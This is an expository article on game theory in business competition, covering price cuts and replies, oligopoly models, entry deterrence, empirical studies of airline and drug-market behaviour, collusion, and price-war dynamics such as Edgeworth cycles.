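# Reasoning about moves and countermoves in business competition: what game theory offers and where it fails

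## Moves, replies and the terms used to analyse them

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid its foundations in a 1944 book, and economists now use it routinely to study oligopolies, which are markets with only a few sellers. In an oligopoly, each firm's prices, products and factories affect the other firms, which may respond. In an article for Econlib, the economists Avinash Dixit and Barry Nalebuff compare a lumberjack, who does not expect the wood to fight back, with a general, who must plan for an enemy that will. A firm with a few close rivals is in the general's position, except that it and its rivals often have something to gain from leaving each other alone.

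### A price cut and its reply

Two firms, A and B, sell similar products at the same price, and each earns 10 per period. If A cuts its price and B does not, A wins customers and earns 13, while B's profit drops to 5. If B matches the cut, those customers return, both firms sell at thinner margins, and each earns 7. Whether A should cut its price therefore depends on how B would respond.

A manager who compares only 10 with 13 will approve the cut, expecting a gain of 3. A manager who also considers B's reply will see that, once A has cut, B gets 7 if it matches and 5 if it doesn't. B will therefore match, and A will fall from 10 to 7, a loss of 3.

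In game theory, the firms in this example are the players and their profits are the payoffs. A strategy is a plan for what a player will do in every situation it might face. A game tree is a diagram of who moves when, what each player can do, and what each earns at every end point. In this tree, A first chooses between holding and cutting. The "hold" branch ends at once, with 10 for each firm. The "cut" branch leads to B, whose choice ends the game with either 13 for A and 5 for B, or 7 for each.

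B's price cut is a countermove, or reply, which is an action a firm takes because of a rival's action. If B had already planned to lower its price that month because its own costs had fallen, the cut would not be a reply, even though A would see the same cut. This makes replies hard to count in market data.

The far-sighted manager solved the tree by backward induction, which means settling the last move first and working back. B prefers 7 to 5, so the "cut" branch is worth 7 to A, which is less than 10. Dixit and Nalebuff call this looking ahead and reasoning back, and note that in principle it solves any game in which players take turns for a finite number of turns. The foresight horizon is the number of future moves a decision maker takes into account, and the hasty manager's horizon stopped at A's own cut.

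The result depends on who can respond to whom. So far only A could start a price cut. Suppose that B can also cut after A has held, and that the period ends before A can respond. B would then cut to earn 13 rather than 10, leaving A with 5. A would earn 7 by cutting first, so it should cut. Now suppose that A can match B's cut. B can see that undercutting would bring it 7 rather than 13, so it leaves its price alone, and A can safely hold. The profits are the same in all three trees, but the advice changes depending on which firm has the last chance to reply.

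### When neither firm can wait

In a sequential game, like the ones above, each player knows the earlier moves when its turn comes. In a simultaneous game each chooses in ignorance of the other's choice, as when two suppliers send sealed bids to the same customer. A table then serves better than a tree. If B has the same opportunities as A, the profits are as follows, with A's first in each pair:

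| | B holds | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 10, 10 | 5, 13 |
| **A cuts** | 13, 5 | 7, 7 |

A best response is the choice that earns a firm the most, given what it expects its rivals to do. If A expects B to hold, its best response is to cut, which earns it 13 rather than 10. If A expects B to cut, its best response is still to cut, which earns it 7 rather than 5. B faces the same payoffs, so its best response is also to cut in either case. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one per firm, in which each is a best response to the others. The only equilibrium here is for both firms to cut, even though both would earn more if both held. This is the prisoners' dilemma, which comes from a story about two suspects who are questioned separately. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both kept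 quiet.

In a game tree, a Nash equilibrium can include a threat that a player would have no reason to carry out. If matching left B with 4 instead of 7 in the version where only A can start a cut, B would lose by matching, since holding would bring it 5. Yet "A holds, and B plans to match any cut" would still be a Nash equilibrium. A does not want to cut if B will match, and B's plan does not reduce its payoff as long as A never cuts. But A has no reason to believe the plan. In 1965 Reinhard Selten addressed this problem with subgame-perfect equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which every threat or promise would be worth carrying out if the moment came. With the original numbers, B's threat meets this condition because matching brings 7 and holding brings 5. With the altered number it does not, unless B can find a commitment, a costly or irreversible step that changes what it will later want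 to do.

Real firms choose among many prices and outputs, so economists use a reaction function, a rule that gives one firm's best price or output for each price or output of its rival. The French mathematician Augustin Cournot used two such functions in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838). He imagined two owners of identical mineral springs who had no production costs and each chose how much water to sell.

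An example with invented numbers shows how his model works. Let the price be 120 minus the total quantity sold. An owner who sells q₁ while the other sells q₂ earns q₁(120 − q₁ − q₂), which is largest when q₁ = 60 − q₂/2. This formula is called the reaction function. Acting together, the owners would each sell 30 at a price of 60 and earn 1,800. But an owner who believes the other will stay at 30 does best to sell 45 and expects to earn 2,025. The other then does best to sell 37.5, the first responds with 41.25, and the other responds with 39.375. The adjustments shrink until both sell 40 at a price of 40 and earn 1,600 each.

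So the owner who broke ranks ends up poorer, just as firm A did. Cournot wrote that he "will soon be punished for his mistake", and that only a formal agreement could keep the two at the more profitable point. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, since 40 is the best response to 40. Oddly, the owners reach it without foreseeing anything. Each assumes the other's latest output is fixed, which is wrong at every step until the end.

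### One-off and repeated games

Firms seldom set a price only once. In a repeated game the same players meet many times, so it matters how long a reply takes. In the price-cut example, A earns 3 more than it would by holding in every period before B answers, and 3 less in every period after. Over four periods, a cut that B matches after one period earns A 13 + 7 + 7 + 7 = 34, against 40 from holding. If B needs two periods, A breaks even. If B needs three, A comes out 6 ahead. Since profit now is generally worth more than profit later, economists also apply a discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit of profit received one period later and lies between 0 and 1. A low δ gives A's early gains more weight relative to its later losses.

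In a chapter on competitive moves in *Competitive Strategy* (1980), Michael Porter of Harvard Business School gave several reasons why a firm like B might be slow to reply. It may not notice the move, or may not see it as a threat. When Timex began selling very cheap watches through drugstores in the early 1950s, the Swiss makers of expensive watches did not seem to regard them as competition. Some replies take years to prepare. A firm can match a price at once, but a new car model took about three years and a large modern blast furnace three to five. A big firm may also be unable to target its reply, and have to give every customer a discount to keep the few that a small rival is courting. Sometimes a firm holds back because the obvious reply would hurt another part of its business.

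### How the ideas reached business

Joseph Bertrand, another French mathematician, reviewed Cournot's book in 1883, forty-five years after it came out, and objected that the two owners would keep undercutting each other without limit. Textbooks have since credited Bertrand with a rival model in which each firm takes the other's price as given and undercuts it slightly to win every buyer, until no profit is left. Magnan de Bornier (1992), in *The “Cournot-Bertrand Debate”*, which includes an English translation of the review, argued that Bertrand had misread Cournot and proposed no such model. He traced the textbook story to an 1898 comment by the American economist Irving Fisher. Others, notably Morrison (1999) in *Dimand-Dore on cournot-bertrand*, have disputed his further claim that Cournot's owners were really setting prices. Fisher himself thought both assumptions unrealistic, writing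 that no businessman takes a rival's output or price as fixed, any more than a chess player assumes that the opponent will let him capture a knight undisturbed. In 1934 the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, in *Market Structure and Equilibrium*, partly answered this objection with a model in which a leading firm allows for how its rival will follow. The economist Eric Maskin, praising the English edition of von Stackelberg's book, noted that the model anticipated subgame-perfect equilibrium by many years.

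The idea of shaping an opponent's replies, as well as foreseeing them, came largely from Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) during the nuclear arms race. Schelling showed that a party to a conflict can gain by worsening its own options, as a general does by burning the bridges behind his troops. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) traces that insight through Selten's work to models by Michael Spence and Avinash Dixit, from the late 1970s and 1980, in which firms build expensive plants to make rivals less aggressive. Porter's *Competitive Strategy* presented retaliation and the prisoners' dilemma to managers with almost no formal theory. In a 1998 introduction, Porter recalled that when he wrote the book, economists lacked the tools to model competition among a few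 interdependent firms. Dixit and Nalebuff's *Thinking Strategically* (1991) then brought the theory itself to general readers, with examples ranging from baseball to the military draft. Publishers Weekly welcomed its lack of formulas.

### Where the advice divides

Advice on what firm A's managers should do differs a good deal. The classical answer is to reason backwards, working out B's last reply and using it to choose A's first move. A related view relies on retaliation. If both firms expect to compete for years, the prospect of a lasting price war may keep either from starting one, and A's task is to make sure B knows that A will respond to a price cut.

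Others doubt that anyone can work out long chains of replies. Dixit and Nalebuff concede that chess is too complex to solve in practice, so players look a few moves ahead and judge the resulting position by experience. Markets have less definite rules than chess. Another school holds that A should plan for how far ahead B actually thinks, because a plan that assumes a far-sighted B can fail against a B that looks one step ahead. Models of level-k reasoning represent that depth as a number. More radically, some argue that A should mostly ignore replies and attend to its customers and costs, because rivals respond less often than the theory assumes. Some forecasters would replace the diagrams with role-play, in which people act as the rival and the forecasters observe what they do.

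These views differ on three questions of fact. The first is whether rivals reply. If B usually fails to notice a price cut, or lets it pass, the hasty manager who expected 13 was closer to the truth than the careful one who expected 7. The second is whether anyone can predict the reply. Backward induction uses B's profits at every end point, which A has to guess. It also assumes that B chooses by those profits, but B may care more about market share or about teaching A a lesson. The third is whether thinking ahead is worth the time and money it takes. A firm that thinks three moves ahead may also decide against a price cut that nobody would have matched.

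## The case for reasoning backwards from the rival's last reply

On the classical view, the value of a move depends on how rivals reply, and a firm can deduce those replies from its rivals' interests. Managers forecast their rivals' behaviour even when they don't mean to. A manager who budgets for higher sales after a price cut, with every other price unchanged, is forecasting that nobody will respond. Working out what each rival would earn from each response makes that forecast explicit, so colleagues can challenge it. Interests are also easier to estimate than intentions. Firm A can't know what B's managers are thinking, but it probably buys the same materials, runs similar machines and sells to the same customers, so it can make a fair guess at what B would gain by matching a price cut.

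A can use the same calculation to decide which of B's threats to discount. It also makes Schelling's commitments work, because a rival that reasons backwards will allow for them. *Quantifying the Strategic Option Value*, a paper on how to value irreversible investments, cites Shapiro's *The Theory of Business Strategy* (1989) and a 1995 article by Adam Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff as part of the idea's spread from economics into business strategy.

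### What a firm gains by moving first

Von Stackelberg's model of a leader and a follower is the simplest case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the price is 100 minus total output and that each unit costs 10 to make. A firm that makes q₁ units while its rival makes q₂ earns q₁(90 − q₁ − q₂), so its profit is highest when q₁ = 45 − q₂/2, which is its reaction function. If both firms choose at the same time, each makes 30 units, the price is 40 and each earns 900.

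If one firm chooses first, in full view of the other, it knows that the follower will make 45 − q₁/2 units. The leader's profit is therefore q₁(45 − q₁/2), which is largest when q₁ = 45. The follower then makes 22.5 units and the price falls to 32.5. The leader earns 1,012.5 and the follower 506.25. The leader expands past 30 because the follower cuts one unit for every two the leader adds.

The follower earns less than when both firms chose blind, even though it knows more. The leader profits from being unable to change its output. Once the follower has settled on 22.5 units, the leader would earn the most, about 1,139, by cutting back to 33.75. But a follower that expected this cut would produce more than 22.5, and if both firms stayed free to adjust, they would end up at 30 each again. The leader therefore gains little by announcing 45 units in a press release, though it might gain a good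 deal from having already built a factory that costs almost nothing to run.

### Threats that a rival can believe

The same reasoning applies to a firm that wants to keep a newcomer out. After entry, the established firm, or incumbent, would in most cases rather cut its output than keep it unchanged. The entrant therefore has no reason to expect unchanged output, though economists of the 1950s often assumed that entrants would expect it. In *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, Dixit (1979; journal version 1980) asked what the incumbent could do before entry to change what it would want to do afterwards.

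In the same market, suppose that a newcomer must spend 750 to set up, and that the whole unit cost of 10 is the cost of capacity, so a firm with a factory can run it at no further cost. The incumbent first chooses its capacity, the newcomer then decides whether to enter, and finally the firms in the market choose their outputs. Backward induction starts with this last stage.

If the incumbent has built nothing in advance, both firms face a cost of 10 per unit after entry. Each makes 30 units and earns 900. The entrant nets 900 − 750 = 150, so it enters. The incumbent earns 900 instead of the 2,025 it would have earned alone by selling 45 units at a price of 55.

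If the incumbent has already paid for 45 units of capacity, it can't recover that money. Producing within that capacity costs it nothing more, so its reaction function shifts from 45 − q₂/2 to 50 − q₂/2. The entrant still pays 10 for each unit, so its reaction function stays at 45 − q₁/2. Solving the two functions together shows that, after entry, the incumbent would make about 36.7 units and the entrant about 26.7, at a price of about 36.7. The entrant would earn 711 before its set-up cost but lose 39 after it, so it stays out and the incumbent keeps its profit of 2,025.

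The factory deters entry only up to a point, because the incumbent would leave about eight units of capacity idle if a rival entered. Suppose entry cost 600. If the incumbent ran all 45 units, the entrant would earn 506 before paying that cost, so it would stay out. But the entrant can work out that the incumbent would choose to produce only 36.7, leaving the entrant 711, so it enters and clears 111. A bigger factory would not help, because the incumbent would not want to use the extra capacity either. Michael Spence had argued in 1977 that firms hold idle capacity to deter entry. AUEB's *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, a set of Greek university lecture notes, explains that Dixit showed Spence's result rested on an equilibrium that was not subgame-perfect.

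At an entry cost of 600, the incumbent has to accept a rival. Its best choice is to build 36.7 units and use them all, which earns it about 978. That is more than the 900 it would earn by choosing at the same time as the entrant, but less than a full leader's 1,012.5. Ellison (2022), in *Strategic Investment*, a set of MIT lecture slides, describes such cases in terms that the economist Joe Bain introduced in 1956. Entry is blockaded if it would fail even if the incumbent ignored the threat, deterred if the incumbent has to change its plans to prevent it, and accommodated if prevention is impossible or too expensive. At an entry cost of 750, the incumbent in the example doesn't have to change its plans except to build early, because a monopolist would build 45 units anyway.

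Other economists soon found that much depends on the details. Schmalensee (1981) slightly modified Dixit's model and found that, with ordinary demand curves, the present value of the monopoly profits an incumbent can protect with this kind of capacity is no more than the capital cost of the smallest efficient firm. If such a firm costs 100 million to build, the incumbent can protect profits worth at most 100 million today. Schmalensee concluded that entry barriers based on economies of scale are generally unimportant. Bagwell and Ramey (1996), in *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction*, added fixed costs that a firm can avoid by leaving the market. An entrant can then build enough capacity to drive the incumbent out, and to prevent this the incumbent typically has to build less than it otherwise would. Allen, Deneckere, Faith and colleagues (2000), in *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier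 to Entry*, assumed that the two firms compete on price after building capacity. They found a wide range of outcomes, including some in which an incumbent that has deterred entry does hold idle capacity.

A firm that commits early also gives up the chance to learn how large the market will be before it builds. Flexible equipment preserves that chance, but it does less to convince a rival that the firm is committed, because the firm can still change its plans.

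### When it is better to move second

The leader in von Stackelberg's model gains because its rival responds by producing less. In price competition, a rival tends to move its price in the same direction as the leader's. Suppose each of two firms sells 60 − 2 × its own price + its rival's price, and has no costs. Each firm's best price is then 15 plus a quarter of its rival's. If both choose at once, each charges 20, sells 40 units and earns 800.

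Knowing this, a firm that sets its price first charges about 21.4, and the follower responds with about 20.4. The leader earns about 804, slightly more than before, but the follower earns about 829 because it benefits from the leader's higher price while undercutting it. Both firms therefore prefer that one of them lead, but each would rather follow.

In *Multimarket Oligopoly*, Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1983) named two ways a firm's best choice can respond to its rival's. Outputs are usually strategic substitutes, meaning that when one firm makes more, the other does best to make less. Prices are usually strategic complements, meaning that when one firm raises its price, the other does best to raise its own. Ellison notes that these patterns depend on the shape of demand and have exceptions.

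The distinction matters for investment as well as timing. In the output example, a machine that lowers one firm's unit cost from 10 to 9 would be worth about 30 if the rival kept its output unchanged. It is worth about 40 once the rival sees the machine and cuts its output. In the pricing example, a subsidy of 1 per unit, which works like a cost saving, would be worth 40.5 if the rival kept its price at 20. It is worth only 37.8 because the rival expects a lower price and reduces its own. A manager who ignored the rival's response would therefore invest too little in cutting costs in the first market and too much in the second. Bulow and colleagues concluded that firms whose choices are strategic complements will underinvest in this way, whereas earlier writers had stressed overinvestment. The abstract of *Multimarket Oligopoly* extends the point to firms with several products, since expanding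 in one market can raise or lower a firm's costs in another and so change how its rivals behave there.

In 1984 Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole sorted these cases by asking whether an investment makes a firm tougher, so that its rival earns less, or softer, so that its rival earns more. Ellison's slides set out what an incumbent should do once it has accepted that a rival will enter:

| | Investment makes the firm tougher | Investment makes the firm softer |
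|---|---|---|
| **Strategic substitutes (usually outputs)** | Invest more: "top dog" | Invest less: "lean and hungry look" |
| **Strategic complements (usually prices)** | Invest less: "puppy dog" | Invest more: "fat cat" |

A top dog builds a large, low-cost plant to make its rival shrink, while a puppy dog stays small and unthreatening so that its rival won't cut prices. An incumbent that still hopes to keep the rival out should always look tough, whichever row of the table it is in. So where firms compete on price, the same low-cost plant may be a good investment before a rival enters and a bad one afterwards.

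Ellison's example of a fat cat is a firm that promises to refund past customers the difference if it later sells to anyone for less. The promise makes future discounts expensive, so the firm can charge more today, knowing that its rival will see that the firm is tied to the higher price and will raise its own price tomorrow. The rival gains even more than the firm that made the promise, just as the follower did in the pricing example.

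Managers may find it hard to tell which row applies to them, since most firms choose both capacity and price. In *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes*, Kreps and Scheinkman modelled two firms that first decide how much to produce, see each other's decisions and then compete on price. Under mild assumptions about demand, the only outcome is the one Cournot found for firms that choose only output. So a cement producer deciding on a new kiln might reasonably treat the decision as part of a contest over output, even if its salespeople negotiate prices every day.

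### Changing the game instead of playing it

Brandenburger, then at Harvard Business School, and Nalebuff, at Yale, thought that managers could change the game itself as well as find the best move in it. They advised firms to do so in their 1995 article, "The Right Game", and the book that followed, *Co-opetition* (1996). A firm might bring in another supplier, rewrite its contracts or alter what its rivals believe. The book groups such changes under players, added values, rules, tactics and scope. Armstrong (1997) pointed out in a review, *Why Can't a Game Be More Like a Business?*, that Brandenburger and Nalebuff did not take their analogies from sports, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

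Their best-known example is the General Motors credit card, which the blog post *Brandenburger's Use of Game Theory* (2010) summarises. Carmakers were spending heavily on incentives at dealerships. General Motors issued a card that let holders put part of their spending on it towards a GM car. Credit on the card goes mainly to people who already plan to buy from GM, whereas a dealership rebate is open to any customer, including one who nearly bought a Ford. So the company could reward its likely buyers and cut its general rebates, which raised its price to everybody else.

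Ford's managers would then see that GM's cars had become more expensive for Ford's likely customers, and could offer smaller rebates themselves. If Ford introduced its own card, its general price would rise too, which would reduce some of the competitive pressure on GM. An ordinary price cut loses its value when a rival copies it, but copying the card helps the firm that moved first, because prices are strategic complements and the card nudges them upwards.

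The reasoning depends on who carries the cards. If each company's card appealed mostly to undecided drivers, the credits would become one more discount, and copying would hurt. A case chosen to illustrate the advice also can't show how often the advice works. It does show that, before launching a loyalty scheme, a manager should find out whether the reward will reach the firm's own customers or its rivals'.

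### Tests on airlines and drug companies

Deterrence is hard to study because an entrant that stays away leaves no record of why. Goolsbee and Syverson (2008), in *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?*, got around this by studying airline routes that Southwest Airlines seemed likely to enter but had not yet entered. For instance, Southwest might already fly from Cleveland and then start serving Washington Dulles without flying between the two. In their data, the chance that Southwest would start a route in a given quarter was about 0.25% when it served one of the two airports and 18.5% when it served both, so the established airlines on the route could see that entry had become more likely.

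Goolsbee and Syverson followed seven major airlines from 1993 to 2004 on 704 routes that Southwest threatened in this way. They compared each airline's fares on a route with its own fares there two to three years before Southwest reached the second airport. Fares were already 17% lower when Southwest arrived at that airport, and a little over 29% lower after it had been flying the route for some time. More than half of the drop therefore came before Southwest flew the route. Fares began to fall about nine months before Southwest opened at the second airport, which makes sense because airlines announce new airports months ahead.

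Goolsbee and Syverson tested whether fares fell only because Southwest had chosen airports where every airline's costs were falling. After controlling for the same airlines' fares from the same airports to places Southwest did not serve, they still found a drop of about 15%. They found no cuts at neighbouring airports. When Southwest threatened a route from Chicago Midway, fares on the matching route from O'Hare barely moved. The airlines were countering Southwest, and they cut fares before it started flying the routes.

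It is much less clear what the airlines hoped to achieve. They did not visibly follow Dixit's model. Goolsbee and Syverson found no statistically significant rise in seats or flights on threatened routes, and planes flew fuller. In the simplest game tree, an early fare cut is also pointless, because Southwest would care about fares after its arrival, and an airline can change those at any time. Selten's chain-store paradox takes this logic further, with backward induction leading an incumbent never to fight entrants. An early cut makes sense only if something carries over from one period to the next. Low fares might signal low costs, as in a 1982 model by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, or they might keep frequent flyers loyal. In an earlier draft, Goolsbee and Syverson found some support for the loyalty explanation, as the cuts were smaller on holiday routes, which carry fewer business travellers.

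They also tried to separate deterrence from preparation for a fight. On 223 other routes, Southwest had announced its service in advance and began flying as soon as it reached the second airport, so the other airlines had little hope of keeping it out. Fares on those routes did not fall significantly until Southwest arrived. That would suggest the airlines cut early only where they thought they might deter it, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out equal cuts on both sets of routes. If deterrence was the aim, it often failed, since Southwest had entered 533 of the 704 threatened routes by the end of 2004. Nobody knows how many it would have entered, or how soon, if fares had stayed high.

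Ellison and Ellison (2011) looked for a different sign of deterrence. When a drug loses its patent, other companies can sell cheap generic copies. They won't copy a drug that hardly sells, and nothing will stop them from copying a bestseller. Prozac faced 21 generic competitors within 18 months. A company has the most reason to try deterrence when its drug has moderate sales, because a small change in the market's appeal might then decide whether anyone enters. So if companies are trying to deter entry, those whose drugs have moderate sales should behave differently from those whose drugs sell very little or very well.

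Pharmacists often fill a prescription for a branded drug with a generic, so persuading doctors to prescribe the drug also helps the copies. A company that wanted to keep generics out would therefore be expected to advertise less, even though its own market would shrink. Ellison and Ellison tested this on 63 drugs whose American patents or exclusive rights expired between 1986 and 1992, sorting them into five groups by revenue over the three years before expiry. The visits in the table are sales representatives' visits to doctors, which Ellison and Ellison valued at an assumed $10 a minute.

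| Revenue group | Average yearly revenue (1982–84 dollars) | Share facing generic entry within three years | Spending on visits to doctors, % of sales | Spending on journal advertising, % of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.9 million | 0% | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| Second | 7.6 million | 43% | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Middle | 22.2 million | 86% | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 52.3 million | 80% | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| Highest | 127.4 million | 92% | 4.2 | 1.8 |

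Both kinds of advertising dip in the second group, where entry was most uncertain. Companies made such visits for nine drugs in that group, and in the year before expiry the visits increased relative to sales for only one of them, compared with a third to a half in the other groups.

The statistical support is thin. Ellison and Ellison ran two tests of whether each pattern really reversed direction. For visits to doctors, the p-values were 0.048 and 0.197, so only one test passed the usual 5% threshold. Neither test passed for journal advertising or for the change in visits in the final year. They also found no convincing sign that companies tried to deter entry by lowering a drug's price or by selling it in more forms and doses, which a generic maker would have to match. They cautioned that they had run many tests to get a few significant results, and that the dip could have causes other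 than deterrence. For example, perhaps only very popular drugs are worth promoting to general practitioners.

The weak results are not strong evidence against deterrence either. When Ellison and Ellison ran their tests on simulated data from 100 markets with a sizeable reversal built in, the tests detected the reversal only 27% to 47% of the time. With only 63 drugs in the actual data, the tests could easily have missed a real effect.

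## How price wars start, continue and stop

Backward induction starts from the last move. Dixit's incumbent and entrant have a last move, but two supermarkets that expect to compete indefinitely have none. Many economists therefore think the prospect of retaliation keeps their prices up, because each weighs the customers it would gain this month by cutting prices against the profits it would lose once the other retaliated.

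A truce would fail if both firms knew when their competition would end. Suppose firms A and B, with the prisoners' dilemma payoffs from the first example, knew that they would compete for exactly twelve months. In the twelfth month, neither would have later retaliation to fear, so both would cut their prices. Since both would do so whatever happened earlier, neither would have a reason to hold its price in the eleventh month, and so on back to the first. A truce can last only if there is always a good enough chance that the firms will compete for another month.

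### What a truce needs

Suppose n identical firms charge the monopoly price and share the monopoly profit π equally. One of them undercuts the rest slightly and takes the whole market. The others answer k periods later, and from then on every firm sells at cost and earns nothing. One unit of profit in every period from now on is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, or 1/(1 − δ), today. Keeping the truce is therefore worth (π/n)/(1 − δ) to each firm. Breaking it brings almost π for k periods and nothing afterwards, which is worth π(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ). The truce holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second:

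δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n

If there are two firms and the reply comes after one period, δ must be at least 0.5. If the reply comes after two periods, δ must be at least the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71. Firms A and B face the same limits, because A's gain per period before the reply equals its loss per period after it.

| Number of firms | Lowest δ if the reply takes 1 period | 2 periods | 4 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
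| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The threat is believable in Selten's sense because a firm can't gain by raising its price when all its rivals sell at cost. The same threat can also support any price between cost and the monopoly level, so the theory doesn't predict a single price.

The condition is surprisingly easy to meet. At an interest rate of 10% a year, two firms could keep a truce even if it took seven years to respond to a price cut, and ten firms could if it took a little over one. The discount factor should also allow for the chance that the market disappears. If that chance is 30% a year, the longest delay that still sustains a truce falls to about eighteen months for two firms and twelve weeks for ten. Most firms can change a price faster than that, so on this arithmetic a few well-established rivals should hardly ever fight price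 wars.

Quick responses to price cuts help to steady prices because they shorten the time in which a cut is profitable. Every cause of delay on Porter's list, such as a rival that doesn't notice the move, makes a cut more tempting. So does a customer that places one large order a year, since the seller that wins it gets the whole year's business before rivals can respond. Public price lists and frequent small orders make cuts less tempting.

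In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that individual concrete suppliers actually charged, hoping that buyers would shop around. Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard reported in 1997 that average prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year. They argued that the suppliers had used the figures to watch each other, and found little evidence that rising demand or costs explained the increase.

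### Secret cuts and busy months

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) offers an explanation for why price wars start even when truces seem easy to keep. Firms often can't see what their rivals are doing. In the model, each firm chooses its own output and sees the market price but not the other firms' outputs, so when the price drops, it can't tell whether a rival has broken the truce or demand is weak. The firms therefore follow a rule that if the price falls below a certain level, they all compete fully for a fixed time and then go back to the truce.

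Jean Tirole's textbook *The Theory of Industrial Organization* (1988) has a simpler version with two firms that set prices. Some months are dead, meaning no customers come, so a firm that sells nothing can't tell whether its rival has secretly undercut it. If δ is 0.9 and one month in ten is dead, a one-month price war after each dead month won't deter secret cuts, but a two-month war will. If four months in ten are dead, the war has to last eight months. If half are dead, no war is long enough to sustain the truce.

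In this model no firm cheats, and every firm can work that out. They still start a price war after a bad month, because if they didn't, a secret price cut would also go unpunished and each firm would want to make one. These wars are part of the cost of keeping the truce, and they end on schedule without any firm having to give in.

Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about timing. In their model, firms can see each other's prices and know how strong demand is before they set their own. Firms are often more tempted to undercut when demand is high, because the firm that cuts its price wins more business immediately while the later punishment stays the same.

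Suppose two firms can share a profit of 100 in an ordinary month and 200 in a boom, when there are twice as many buyers. The two kinds of month are equally likely, and δ is 0.55. A firm that undercuts gains an extra 50 in an ordinary month or 100 in a boom, but loses future profits from the truce worth about 92. Undercutting therefore pays in booms but not in ordinary months. The firms can save the truce by lowering their boom price until they share only about 157. A firm then gains about 79 by undercutting, which equals the value of the future profits it would lose. Since 157 from twice as many buyers is less per buyer than 100, the price is lower in a boom than in an ordinary month.

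The apparent price war here is a planned concession that prevents a real one. The result also depends on how long booms last. John Haltiwanger and Joseph Harrington showed in 1991 that if demand rises and falls in a predictable cycle, firms are most tempted to cut prices when demand is falling, because they have less future profit to protect.

Each account has some historical support. In 1983 Robert Porter studied weekly records of the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railways that carried grain east from Chicago in the 1880s. He found that prices switched between cooperative and competitive phases in a way that changes in demand alone did not explain. Glenn Ellison re-examined the same records in 1994 and found more support for Green and Porter's account than for Rotemberg and Saloner's. The American car industry provides an example that fits Rotemberg and Saloner's account.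 Timothy Bresnahan found in 1987 that carmakers priced competitively in 1955, a boom year, but much more cooperatively in 1954 and 1956.

### Undercutting in turns

Some price wars recur so regularly that neither secrecy nor an unexpected change in demand seems to explain them. *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* (Maskin and Tirole, 1988) models firms that take turns setting prices, so each is stuck with its price while the other responds. When a firm moves, it considers only its rival's current price. One possible result is an Edgeworth cycle, in which the firms undercut each other step by step until one raises its price sharply.

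Suppose two petrol stations with no costs can charge any whole number from 0 to 6. Drivers buy a quantity equal to 6 minus the lower price, all from the cheaper station. A monopolist would charge 3 and earn 9, so two stations sharing the market at that price would earn 4.5 each. If both care almost as much about future profits as present ones, the following cycle is an equilibrium. It starts with station B charging 0 and station A about to move.

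| Turn | Station that moves | New price | Its profit that turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | A | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | B | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | A | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | B | 0 | 0 |

At turn 2, B could earn 9 instead of 8 by cutting its price straight to 3. But A would then go to 2, and the profitable part of the cycle would end sooner, so B cuts just enough to win the customers. At turn 6, B could match A's price of 1 and earn 2.5. It cuts to 0 instead, because A then has to decide whether to raise its price.

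Neither station wants to raise the price first, because the one that does earns less. Over the six turns, A, which jumped first, earns 14 and B earns 16. But if both stay at 0, neither earns anything. In equilibrium, a station facing a price of 0 jumps to 5 about seven times in ten and otherwise waits for the other to jump. Each station averages about 2.3 per turn, roughly half of what it would earn if they shared the market at 3.

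Prices can also stay constant in the same model. If each firm expects its rival to respond to a price cut with a deeper cut and to ignore a price rise, neither has a reason to change its price. Maskin and Tirole found that the only symmetric equilibrium the firms would not want to renegotiate is one of this kind, at the monopoly price. Their theory therefore explains how a price cycle continues better than why some markets have cycles and others have stable prices.

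Retail petrol fits the pattern well. In *Edgeworth Cycles and Focal Prices*, Noel (2004) noted that researchers had found apparent cycles in many petrol markets. He used computer simulations to show that such cycles can also arise with three firms, differing products and limits on capacity. At the 22 Toronto stations he examined in a 2007 study, prices jumped about once a week and then slid back over several days. The large oil companies usually started the rises, and the independent stations usually started the cuts. That makes sense because a company with many stations can raise prices across enough of the market at once to persuade others to follow.

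In Perth, Western Australia, a law that took effect in 2001 made every petrol station set its price once a day, at the same time as all the others. Zhongmin Wang found in 2009 that the price cycles continued, but that which big company raised prices first became unpredictable, as one would expect if each hoped another would go first. David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos studied the city over a longer period and reported in 2019 that BP had gradually taught its rivals to raise prices every Thursday and cut them by a regular amount on the days between, after which margins widened. So sellers can keep cutting prices every week even when they have largely stopped competing on price.

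### Fighting for market share

All these models assume that firms want profit. Many managers aim instead for market share or for beating a particular competitor, and retaliation deters them much less. Suppose A and B each care only about how much more they earn than the other. That difference is 0 whether both hold their prices or both cut them, so neither minds a price war. If only A cuts, it gets ahead by 8, so A will cut at any discount factor.

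In *Competitor Orientation* (1996), Armstrong and Fred Collopy tested whether people will give up profit to hurt a rival. Participants chose between pricing plans, some of which earned less but hurt the rival more. Those who saw figures for the rival's profit were more willing to give up some of their own. This suggests that a routine report comparing a firm with its competitors could make its managers more aggressive, even if nobody has told them to win market share.

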